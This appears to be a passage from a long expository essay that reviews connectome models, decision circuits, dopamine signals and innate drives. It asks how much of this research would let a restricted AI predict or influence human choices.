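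Jonas and Kording concluded that more data will not by itself give neuroscientists a real understanding of the brain. This is less reassuring for AI safety than it may seem, because the prediction test doesn't require understanding. The simulation predicts everything the chip does, whether or not anyone knows why. The failure also came from the particular methods used. Electrical engineers understand the same chip very well, and a more capable reasoner might reach the same understanding from the wiring diagram.

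But even a perfect diagram of the chip would not show which game is being played, because the game is stored in a cartridge and the same transistors will run any program written for them. A brain does not separate program from hardware so cleanly, because learning changes the synapses and cells themselves. A map of a brain would therefore have to capture those changes to include what the person knows and wants.

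### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

Neuroscientists have such a map, without most of the molecular detail, for the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, to build a model of 127,400 neurons. Each follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

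dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if inhibitory. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Starting from rest, this takes simultaneous input through about 160 excitatory synapses. The change of 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the only value the researchers left free to adjust. The others came from earlier experiments, the connectome and predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses.

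This model is much cruder than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and its neurons differ only in their connections. Even so, when the researchers activated the sugar-sensing cells, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall distribution, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 shuffled brains. The laws were the same in both cases, so the response must have come from the wiring.

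The team also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend their mouthparts, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the types, although always predicting no response would have been right about 87 percent. Across 164 predictions of various kinds, the model was right 91 percent of the time, or 84 percent excluding this experiment.

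The model's most impressive success was predicting a behaviour that nobody had described. It predicted that a certain class of taste cells would discourage flies from feeding, although some scientists had thought these cells helped attract flies to mildly salty food. It also predicted that, unlike bitter-sensing cells, they would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. A map of the wiring can therefore be enough to work out an animal's behaviour, at least when the path from taste to movement is short.

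The predictions also held in flies other than the one whose brain was mapped, so they relied on wiring that flies share. A similar map of a human brain might reveal reflexes common to everyone, but a person's attitude to a gamble probably depends more on differences between people, including what each has learned. The fly model also omits internal states such as hunger, so it cannot reproduce the difference between a hungry fly and one that has just eaten.

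### What a connectome leaves out

Some of the model's errors show that a map of synapses also leaves out where certain signals go. The model gave no role to Usnea, a type of neuron that matters for feeding. Usnea stopped contributing to feeding when the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act far from a synapse.

While a young mammal suckles, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases milk. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but it still took decades to build a model that produced the bursts from the properties of individual cells. In the model that worked, from 2008, neurons released chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding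 tissue.

The range of time scales in the brain is another difficulty. Animals learn to avoid a new food if they become ill a few hours after eating it, but not if the illness comes a few minutes or a few days later. Chemical changes in the cortex that last between three and eight hours seem to explain this. Someone who tested the same neurons for only a few seconds at a time would find the neurons' behaviour baffling. Many receptors, including all dopamine receptors, also work by starting a chain of reactions inside the cell, which can change its channels, synapses or gene activity for hours or longer.

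Channel densities may be especially important. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 versions of the lobster circuit that produced similar rhythms from different settings. The circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in each cell's channels. Yet standard connectomes contain almost no information about channels.

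These gaps make a failed simulation hard to repair. The fly researchers could spot their mistakes by comparing their results with experiments on real flies. Without knowing how a circuit should behave, an AI could not tell whether its simulation was wrong because of a missing receptor, a bad estimate or a connection in the wrong place. It might use knowledge of human behaviour to find out, but a restricted AI is not supposed to have any.

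### Measuring one human brain

These gaps give no reason to think that sufficiently detailed measurement is impossible. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses one way to add molecular detail. Technicians would swell a piece of brain until an ordinary microscope could resolve its synapses, then attach fluorescent tags to the receptors. To tell many proteins apart, they could repeatedly wash out one set of tags and apply another. The most likely failure is that they could not distinguish enough of the membrane proteins.

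Such a scan would require dead tissue, so it would not record the person's passing thoughts. But lasting memories and preferences probably don't depend on continuous electrical activity in the brain, because patients keep them after surgery in which deep cooling stops that activity.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the field is a long way from working out minds from molecules. No method has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to separate individual spikes. Wiring maps and activity recordings rarely come from the same animal, and nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost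 $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

The shortage of data is a more fundamental obstacle than computing power. Large clusters have already run simulations close to the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons, and the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that mice and humans would need enormous investment. Capable AI could shorten these timelines, particularly if developers set it to work on emulation, as Hubinger suggested for STEM AI.

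Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

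This distinction matters less to a developer trying to avoid human models than it does to neuroscientists. The diary model could predict many of the writer's choices and would pass the prediction test without representing any synapses. It would also be much cheaper than a brain scan. An AI with access to both ordinary writing and molecular neuroscience has little reason to work out human psychology from molecules, which is harder.

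An AI with only molecular data has to take the harder route, and its success depends on what the data describe. General laws of channels and synapses are compatible with an enormous range of brains, including those of people who take the 50 dollars and people who take the coin flip. A complete measurement of one person's brain might determine which that person would choose, apart from the effects of chance and surroundings. An AI that could emulate that brain could also offer the emulation the 50 lotteries from the Zurich experiment, fit prospect theory to the answers and use the result as a first guess about other people. A developer should therefore treat a sufficiently detailed scan of a human brain as personal data, like the diary, even if the file lists only molecules and their positions.

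## Circuits that weigh evidence and reward

Scientists who want to see a decision form have to record from neurons while an animal decides, because a scan shows only the parts of the brain. Systems neuroscientists who do this have found neurons whose firing builds up as evidence arrives, and others whose firing changes when a reward is better or worse than the animal expected. Some models of these circuits include the measured properties of receptors, so they show how much of a choice the molecular level explains and how much needs another explanation.

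### Monkeys that judge moving dots

Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a patch of dots was moving in. Some of the dots moved together, while the rest jumped to random places. The percentage that moved together, called the coherence, set the difficulty. At zero coherence, the dots had no overall direction. On average, the monkeys needed a coherence of about 15 percent to be right 82 percent of the time.

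In each trial, the monkey kept its eyes on a central point while the dots moved for half a second to two seconds. After a delay, the point disappeared, and the monkey looked at one of two targets to give its answer. Correct answers earned a drink, and the researchers limited daily water so that the monkeys would work for it.

The researchers recorded from 104 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the cortex that helps direct the eyes. Each neuron fires when the monkey prepares to look at a particular part of the scene. The researchers put one target in that part and the other well outside it, so they could see the neuron's firing change as the monkey came to favour one answer.

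Firing began to change about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared. It rose before the monkey chose the neuron's target and fell before the monkey chose the other target. With strong motion, one neuron averaged 39 spikes per second before choices of its own target and 14 before choices of the other. At zero coherence it still averaged 32 and 18, although the dots gave the monkey no reason to prefer either target. Across all the neurons, stronger motion made firing climb sooner and further, but by the time the eyes moved, the rate was nearly the same at every coherence. A process that accumulates evidence up to a fixed bound, as in the drift-diffusion model, would produce this pattern.

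The monkeys' mistakes helped to separate the effect of the dots' motion from the effect of the choice. At a coherence of 12.8 percent, one neuron fired 40 times per second when the monkey correctly chose the neuron's target and 15 times when it correctly chose the other target. When the monkey was wrong, the neuron fired 27 times per second if the monkey had chosen the neuron's target and 25 if it had chosen the other. The motion and the choice therefore affected this neuron about equally.

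Some of the difference was there before the dots appeared. On trials with the weakest motion, the neurons fired about 2 spikes per second faster if the monkey later chose their target. Shadlen and Newsome interpret this as a sign of bias, which corresponds to a shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model.

By the end of the viewing period, a quarter-second of one neuron's firing was enough to predict the monkey's choice almost perfectly. That is close to one bit of information per choice, far more than any gene or cell measurement provides about a person. But the prediction required an electrode in that monkey's brain, a test of which part of the scene the neuron responded to, and a task in which looking at that part meant a particular answer.

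### Does the ramp exist on a single trial?

A gradual climb in a neuron's average firing can be misleading, because the average would also climb gradually if firing jumped suddenly from low to high at a different moment on each trial. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* by recording from as many as 203 LIP neurons at once, so they could combine the neurons' activity on a single trial rather than average over many trials.

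On single trials, the combined activity wandered up and down while drifting towards one choice. The spread between trials grew with time, and the correlations between one moment and the next closely matched those of a random walk. A small subset of neurons, about 15 percent of the sample, carried most of the signal. Their preferred location contained the target on the side opposite the recording, and their simple average looked much like the signal from the whole population.

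Researchers also dispute what the activity means. According to *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex*, much of the climb probably reflects preparation for the eye movement. Shadlen and Newsome had tested a version of this objection on 45 neurons, and the strength of the motion still affected firing after they accounted for differences in the timing, speed and accuracy of the eye movements. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, monkeys had to make other eye movements before they could report their choice, which separated the decision from the next movement. The researchers concluded that decisions in LIP are not tied to one fixed set of eye positions.

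### Wang's model of two competing groups

A typical cortical neuron loses most of the effect of a brief input within about 20 milliseconds, but the monkeys' decisions could take most of a second. The recordings don't explain how neurons accumulate evidence for that long. Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, proposed that the neurons maintain the evidence by exciting one another.

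Wang simulated 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons. One group of 240 excitatory neurons receives more input when the dots move left, and another group of 240 when they move right. The connections within each group are 1.7 times as strong as the baseline, so activity in a group sustains itself. Both groups also excite the inhibitory neurons, which suppress both groups. As one group becomes more active than the other, the inhibition it causes reduces the other group's activity, which makes that group less able to sustain itself. Eventually neurons in the winning group fire about 20 times per second and those in the losing group about 3. The winning group continues to fire after the dots disappear, so the network also stores the choice during the delay.

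Wang took most of the model's settings from an earlier simulation of memory rather than choosing them to match the decision data. The network needed a coherence of about 9 percent to be right 82 percent of the time, while monkeys in two experiments needed averages of 6 and 15 percent. Its decisions took from 200 milliseconds with strong motion to 800 with weak motion. Monkeys took about 100 milliseconds longer, which is reasonable because they also have to see the dots and move their eyes.

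At zero coherence the network chose each side about half the time. Removing all the randomness from the simulated dots hardly changed the network's behaviour, because most of the noise came from background activity in the rest of the brain.

### Why the receptor matters

Wang also gives a simplified equation for the difference X between the two groups' activity:

dX/dt = (−X + wX)/τ + (input for left − input for right) + noise

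The time constant τ describes how quickly the current through a receptor fades after a spike. The term −X/τ is this fading, and wX/τ is the activity that the group feeds back to itself, where w is the strength of the feedback. Together they come to −(1 − w)X/τ, so the difference fades with a longer time constant:

τ_effective = τ/(1 − w)

If w is 0.9, the group replaces nine-tenths of what it loses, and evidence lasts ten times as long as it would without feedback. That gives about 1 second of accumulation with NMDA receptors, which have a time constant of about 100 milliseconds, but only about 20 milliseconds with AMPA receptors, which have a time constant of about 2 milliseconds. If w is exactly 1, evidence does not fade and the equation becomes the drift-diffusion model.

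In principle, a circuit with only AMPA receptors could also accumulate evidence for a second, but w would have to be almost exactly 0.998, since 0.997 gives 0.67 seconds and 0.999 gives 2 seconds. With slow NMDA receptors, the wiring can be less exact, because changing w from 0.9 to 0.899 or 0.901 changes the time by only 1 percent. When Wang gave the connections within the full network only fast AMPA receptors, the network settled on an answer almost as soon as the dots appeared and made little use of later evidence.

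The time constant comes from the molecular tier. Researchers can measure it in a slice of brain by recording how a current fades, without knowing what the cell does. The value of w depends on which neurons connect and how strongly, and the receptor's chemistry doesn't determine it. With the same NMDA receptors, the circuit accumulates evidence for 0.1 seconds if w is 0 and for 0.2 seconds if w is 0.5. The circuit produces a decision like the monkeys' only when it combines the receptor with suitable wiring.

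Wang tested this in the full network by changing the strength of the connections within each group without changing the receptors. These strengths are multiples of a baseline, so they are on a different scale from w. When the strength was 1.4 instead of 1.7, the two groups fired about equally in response to weak motion, and the network reached no decision. *Reproducing a decision-making network in a virtual visual discrimination task* describes the same failure in a separate simulation. At 1.8, the network decided in about half the time but made more mistakes, with accuracy at 6.4 percent coherence falling from 72 to 60 percent.

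Small differences in wiring can also create a preference. Wang started with connections of strength 1.8 in both groups, then weakened those in one group. At zero coherence, the network chose the other side 53 percent of the time when the connections were 1 percent weaker, and 74 percent of the time when they were 5 percent weaker. An AI that knew everything about the receptors could not tell whether such a network favoured a side, or which one.

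### Other circuits that could do the same

*A Fluctuation-Driven Mechanism for Slow Decision Processes in Reverberant Networks* offers another possible explanation besides Wang's. In this account, the network can remain undecided until a random fluctuation pushes it towards one answer. This can take a long time even if the synapses are fast, and the paper also tests the idea in a network whose synapses act instantly.

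The inhibitory neurons in Wang's network respond to both groups alike, but recordings have since shown that real inhibitory neurons can be as selective for a choice as excitatory ones. Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023), in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, made the model's inhibitory neurons selective too. Their model can make decisions with weaker or stronger excitation than Wang's model needs.

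Because this is another case of degeneracy, slow and accurate decisions do not show that a circuit relies on NMDA receptors. Experiments that interfere with the receptors provide stronger evidence of their role.

### Ketamine and the monkeys' choices

Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, so it can be used to test the model. In *A circuit mechanism for decision-making biases and NMDA receptor hypofunction*, Cavanagh, Lam and colleagues (2020) showed two monkeys a pair of sequences side by side, each with eight bars of different heights. A cue at the start indicated whether to choose the sequence with taller or shorter bars on average.

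Even without the drug, when the averages were close, the monkeys tended to choose the sequence whose bars varied more, although the variation was irrelevant to the task. People have the same bias. The researchers also found it in a version of Wang's network, and traced it to the way neurons respond to input. A neuron barely reacts to weak input, but above a certain level its firing rises roughly in proportion.

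Suppose a neuron responds only to the part of an input above 4 units. Two bars of height 5 then produce a response of 1 each, or 2 in total. Bars of height 3 and 7 have the same average, but they produce responses of 0 and 3, or 3 in total. Compared with a bar of height 5, the taller bar adds 2 to the response and the shorter bar removes only 1, so the more variable sequence has an advantage.

The team then simulated three impairments, all of which made the network less accurate. Weakening the NMDA receptors on excitatory neurons also increased the influence of variation relative to that of the average. Weakening them on inhibitory neurons reduced this bias, and weakening the sensory input left it about the same.

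The direction in which ketamine changes the bias therefore depends on which neurons lose more NMDA current, so it cannot be predicted just from knowing that ketamine blocks NMDA receptors. In the simulations, weakening the receptors proportionally on both kinds of neuron did not even reduce the network's sensitivity to the average.

The researchers gave the monkeys a low dose of ketamine in 33 sessions and salt water in 30. For about half an hour after each ketamine injection, the monkeys made many more mistakes. The average height of the bars had much less influence on their choices, while the influence of variation in height hardly changed, so the bias became relatively stronger. Of the three simulated impairments, only weaker NMDA receptors on excitatory neurons predicted this pattern.

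The result supports the model, but it doesn't show that the drug acted on this circuit. An injection reaches the whole brain, and the researchers compared only three main explanations. Ketamine also made the monkeys answer at random more often, even on easy trials. The rate of random errors rose from almost zero to about 12 percent in one monkey and from 1 to 7 percent in the other. The stronger bias remained after the researchers accounted for these errors.

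A second monkey experiment also found that ketamine affects decisions in LIP. Suda and Uka (2022), in *The NMDA receptor antagonist ketamine impairs and delays context-dependent decision making*, had monkeys switch between judging the direction of dots and judging their depth. Under ketamine, the monkeys made more mistakes when the two tasks required different answers, and they began the decision later. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* reports that human volunteers, by contrast, decided too early.

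### Learning what is worth choosing

A monkey in Shadlen and Newsome's experiment first had to learn that looking at the correct target earned a drink. A standard account of such learning uses the reward prediction error, which in the L-DOPA experiment was simply the reward minus the expectation. The version for events that unfold over time is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the value the animal had assigned to its situation, and V(next) is the value of the situation it is entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because of the term γV(next), good news about a future reward also produces an error, before any reward arrives.

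Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. The animal starts with no expectations, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and after each trial the light's value rises by half the error when the juice arrives. Nothing predicts the light, so the value just before it stays at zero. The error when the light appears is 0.9 times the light's value, and the error when the juice arrives is 1 minus the light's value.

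| Trial | Value of the light before the trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error gradually moves from the juice to the light. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error at the time the juice was due is 0 − 0.875, or −0.875.

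In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much this way. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* explains that the neurons respond with a burst to an unexpected reward but not to one the animal has learned to expect. After learning, they respond to the cue instead, and *Addiction as a disorder of belief* adds that their firing drops below its normal rate if the reward does not arrive. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, this pattern strongly suggests that the bursts are involved in learning, because animals learn from rewards that surprise them.

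The signal can also reflect what a particular animal likes. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, researchers recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while monkeys saw one of three cues. Each cue meant an even chance of two amounts of juice: 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, or 0.9 or 1.2. The overall average was 0.65, so the cues produced prediction errors of −0.4, 0 and +0.4, measured in millilitres. When the juice arrived, the better outcome of each gamble was always 0.15 millilitres above that gamble's average.

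The neurons' response to this extra 0.15 millilitres depended on how much the monkeys valued a little more juice at that amount, which the researchers had worked out from the monkeys' choices between gambles. Neurons that tracked only the volume of juice should have responded equally in all three gambles. The responses therefore carry the same kind of information as the number that describes a person's attitude to risk, and an AI trained on such recordings could learn about an animal's preferences without seeing its choices.

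### What dopamine neurons signal

Researchers still disagree about how much dopamine activity the equation explains. In *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz (2013) defended a broad version of the theory, in which the signal can rise or fall, reflects subjective value, and responds mainly to reward and only slightly to punishment.

In its simplest form, the theory treats the error as a single number with no information about its cause. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) found that the pattern of activity across a group of neurons also contains information about what was unexpected. Some dopamine activity may not be a prediction error. *Signals of anticipation of reward and of mean reward rates* cites animal experiments that found such activity, and suggests that the average rate of reward can motivate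 an animal even when nothing surprises it.

More recent work has challenged the theory further. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it, instead of predicting rewards from cues. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum reflects how unexpected an action is, regardless of its value. They suggest that this second signal helps animals form habits by strengthening actions they often repeat.

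These disputes affect what an AI could learn from dopamine recordings. If dopamine signals only a single number for each surprise, the recordings would show how much an animal values something. A richer signal might also show what the animal expected and what it usually does.

### Choice signals across the mouse brain

In most of the experiments so far, researchers recorded from one or two areas they had chosen in advance. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, set out to record from nearly the whole brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The probes covered 279 brain areas and detected 621,733 units, each a single neuron or a group of neurons that the software could not separate. Of these, 75,708 met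 the standard for a well-isolated neuron.

A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. Correct turns earned a drop of water. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes invisible. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, it appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, so a mouse that kept track of the more likely side could often guess correctly without seeing the patch. The mice were right on 81 percent of all trials and 59 percent of those with an invisible patch.

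The researchers looked for neurons whose firing differed between left and right choices during the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. They compared trials that matched in other respects, so the patch's position could not explain the difference. About 4 percent of neurons met this test, while 0.5 percent fired differently depending on the patch's position in the 100 milliseconds after it appeared. Choice signals appeared in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest were in the hindbrain and midbrain, although most earlier research on such decisions had focused on the cortex, midbrain and basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum.

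Other signals were even more widespread. The researchers could tell from activity in almost every region whether the mouse had just received water or an error noise, though much of this activity may come from licking. They could estimate the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions in their main analysis.

Decision-related activity in a region doesn't show that the region helps make the choice. Some of it may be preparation for the movement, or a copy of a command from another region. Meshulam and colleagues note that other researchers have silenced regions with such activity and sometimes seen little change in behaviour. Their own data cannot show what each region contributes, and the task explains only a small part of most neurons' activity.

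Newer probes may help establish the order of events. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels at once in mice that had learned complicated sequences of licks, and traced where and when decision signals emerged across more than 20 brain regions.

The mouse map shows that information about choices is spread through much of the brain, so the developer of a restricted AI could not remove it from a large set of brain recordings by leaving out a few "decision areas". Excluding the record of what the animal saw, did and received would work better, because the spikes are much harder to interpret without that record.

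### Applying the three tests to animal circuits

The three tests concern human choices, but these findings come almost entirely from animals. Wang's model and the reward prediction error are general procedures for choosing and learning, so by themselves they fail the specificity test. The prediction error is also a standard part of machine learning, so an AI could learn it from a textbook on training robots even if neuroscience were removed from its training data.

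The findings also fail the prediction test without added information about people. Wang's model could help explain why the person choosing between 50 dollars and a coin flip takes a second or two, but like the drift-diffusion model, it does not supply the value of each option to that person. With equal inputs and symmetrical wiring, it selects each option half the time, which provides zero bits of information about the person's choice. The learning equation could supply the values, but only from a record of the rewards the person had received.

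In the animal experiments, the researchers knew the missing facts because they had created most of them. They made the monkeys thirsty, decided that one eye movement meant "left" and another meant "right", and offered exactly two options. The model has two groups of neurons because the task had two answers. It describes how an animal chooses between options that someone else has set, but not how the animal comes to want something or notices that it has a choice.

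Circuit research comes closer to passing the influence test. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, William Newsome and colleagues passed small currents through a motion-sensitive area of monkey cortex, and the monkeys more often reported the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The currents gave the researchers control over a particular answer, which neither ketamine nor the laws of the synapse provide. But the researchers first had to put an electrode in the right place and find out which direction the neurons there preferred.

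Someone who knows about the bias towards variable evidence could use it without an electrode, making an option more attractive by presenting a few very strong points and a few weak ones instead of several moderate ones. Cavanagh and colleagues show earlier results from human volunteers next to their monkey results, so an AI that read the article to learn about NMDA receptors would also learn that people share the bias.

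## What animal circuits reveal about people

At least some findings about animal decisions, such as the bias towards variable evidence, also hold for people. Researchers can test how similar the two are by giving animals and people the same task and fitting the same model to both.

### Rats and people counting clicks

Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, studied how 19 rats and three people accumulate evidence. Each rat held its nose in an opening while randomly timed clicks came from speakers on its left and right. When the clicks stopped, the rat had to poke its nose into an opening on the side that had played more clicks. The people did a similar task on a computer with headphones, and four people did a visual version with flashing bars.

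Because the researchers knew when every click occurred, they could separate two sources of error that the drift-diffusion model combines. A listener may misjudge a click as it arrives, or may lose track of the total while waiting for the next one. In slightly simplified form, the running total x changes by

dx = λx dt + s dW + (right clicks − left clicks)

If λ is negative, the total fades towards zero, so early clicks count for less, while a positive λ makes the total grow by itself, so they count for more. The amount of random drift in memory is s. Each click changes the total by about 1, with a random error of variance σ², and a click that comes soon after another has less effect.

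The best estimate of s, the noise in memory, was zero for all seven people and for 13 of the 19 rats. Most errors therefore came from taking in the clicks rather than from remembering them. The researchers checked this by comparing trials that differed in length but had the same numbers of left and right clicks. A noisy memory would have made rats less accurate on longer trials. The example rat was instead more accurate on them, as the model predicted, because widely spaced clicks interfere less with one another.

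The species differed most clearly in σ², which averaged 1.90 for rats, 0.50 for people who heard clicks and 0.24 for people who saw flashes. The average size of λ was 0.91 per second in rats and 0.23 in people, which corresponds to memories that last about 1.1 and 4.3 seconds. But the longest trials were 1 second for rats and 4 seconds for people, so some of this difference may come from the tasks. In rats, a click immediately after another had only 17 percent of its usual effect. People showed much less of this interference, but their clicks were at least 30 milliseconds apart, so some of this difference may also come from the tasks.

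Some differences between species remain when researchers match the tasks more closely. When people, rats and mice play the same game with flashing lights, people wait for the most evidence before they answer, rats for less, and mice for the least.

### Using a rat's settings to predict a person

Suppose a person hears 12 clicks on the right and 8 on the left. If we ignore fading and interference, the final total averages 4, with a variance of 20σ². With the human value of σ², the standard deviation is 3.2, and the model predicts that the person will answer "right" about 90 percent of the time. With the rat value, the standard deviation is 6.2 and the predicted share falls to 74 percent.

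A predictor with the human setting carries about 0.52 bits of information about the person's answer. One with the rat setting is too cautious but still carries 0.41 bits. An AI that had studied only rats would therefore have about four-fifths of the available information about this choice.

Most of this knowledge isn't specific to people. Anyone who guessed that a listener would pick the side with more clicks about three times in four would do equally well. The rat experiments mainly supply rough settings and evidence for the procedure, which the drift-diffusion model already describes.

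The settings also depend on the situation. In *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* (Piet, El Hady and Brody, 2018), rats changed how quickly they discounted old clicks when the researchers changed how often the correct answer switched. The rats discounted at the best possible rate given the noise in their hearing, whereas earlier work had found that people do not discount at the optimal rate. But participants in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues, 2026) partly adjusted their rule for when to stop gathering evidence as conditions changed.

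The value of σ² may not even hold for rats when the number of pulses changes. Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015), in *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, had rats count flashes on each side and found that the standard deviation of the rats' estimates grew in proportion to the number of flashes, so four times as many flashes would quadruple it. As the journal's reviewers pointed out, the model that Brunton and colleagues used assumes instead that the variance grows in proportion to the number of pulses, so the standard deviation would only double.

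None of these settings describes what anyone wants. An AI could know the exact values of λ and σ² for the person in the scanner and still not know whether that person would take the 50 dollars.

### Where rewards come from

The equation for the reward prediction error also does not explain why juice is rewarding, or why company, warmth or winning a fight might be.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks the answer to this question lies in particular parts of the brain. He divides the brain into two systems, both of which span the three tiers, since each has its own molecules, cells and circuits. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), he proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, produce nothing useful at first and improve only through learning. He also places the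 hippocampus and part of the amygdala in this learning system. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that evolved for particular purposes and work from birth. They produce hunger, pain and social drives, and they send the learning system signals that guide what it learns.

Genes still set the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each part learns, so it is not a blank slate. But they do not give it knowledge of faces or dollars.

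As evidence, Byrnes cites some researchers' view that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements, which would leave the brainstem to do it. Similar cortical tissue also handles vision, language and planning, as one would expect if similar learning procedures received different inputs. The genome is probably too small to list the exact connections of the cerebellum's 50 billion or so granule cells, which are small neurons, so Byrnes thinks these connections are partly random. The cells that receive signals from the granule cells would then have to learn what the signals mean.

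According to an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, because a system with many specialised jobs might need many specialised parts. The essay supports Byrnes but describes the details of his theory as far from validated. Byrnes gives most weight to how many other facts he has explained by assuming the theory is true. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because he also judges whether the explanations succeed.

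The hypothalamus does change with experience. In mice, one of its circuits makes an animal more aggressive after repeated wins. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which changes a single number without learning anything about the world.

The theory must also explain how an inborn drive can respond to something a person has learned about. *Asterisk* illustrates Byrnes's answer with laughter. A baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but basically safe, such as tickling. According to Byrnes, another circuit receives signals from many neurons in the learning system and learns to predict when the inborn circuit will produce laughter. Connections that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the rest weaken. Years later, neurons that represent an awkward remark may activate the same prediction, and the person laughs without being touched. Byrnes suggests there may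 be hundreds or thousands of these predicting circuits.

Money could acquire its value in a similar way. The brain needs no inborn circuit for recognising dollars if it has learned that they lead to food, comfort or admiration. On this account, an AI that knew every human drive would have a good idea of why people want money, but not of whether a particular person would choose a guaranteed 50 dollars over a gamble.

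### What a map of the cortex would record

If Byrnes is right, a map of an animal's cortex mostly records what that animal has learned. He compares it to the trained parameters of an artificial neural network, which reveal the learning procedure only indirectly. A map of the hypothalamus would be more useful for finding out what a species is built to want, because it would show many circuits, each with its own job.

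How useful a cortical map is for predicting people would depend on whose cortex it is. A map of a mouse's visual cortex might show what the mouse had learned to see, while a sufficiently detailed map of a person's whole cortex could include what that person knows about dollars and whom they trust.

Byrnes would like scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the learning procedures of the cortex much later. He worries that knowledge of the cortex could help developers build powerful AI before anyone knows how to give it something like compassion. He thinks human social drives are among the most important things for safety researchers to understand, but under the proposal for restricted AI, the AI is supposed to know as little about them as possible. Both aims are achievable if people do this research themselves, but giving it to a restricted AI would mean training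 the AI on human motives.

### Neurons for company and aggression

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied the need for company in mice in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They separated adult sisters for up to five days and measured how much time the sisters spent interacting when reunited. Longer isolation led to more interaction, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need that had built up over five days.

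Researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and inactive when it had company. When the researchers used light to switch these neurons on in mice that already had companions, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Switching the neurons off made isolated mice less eager for company.

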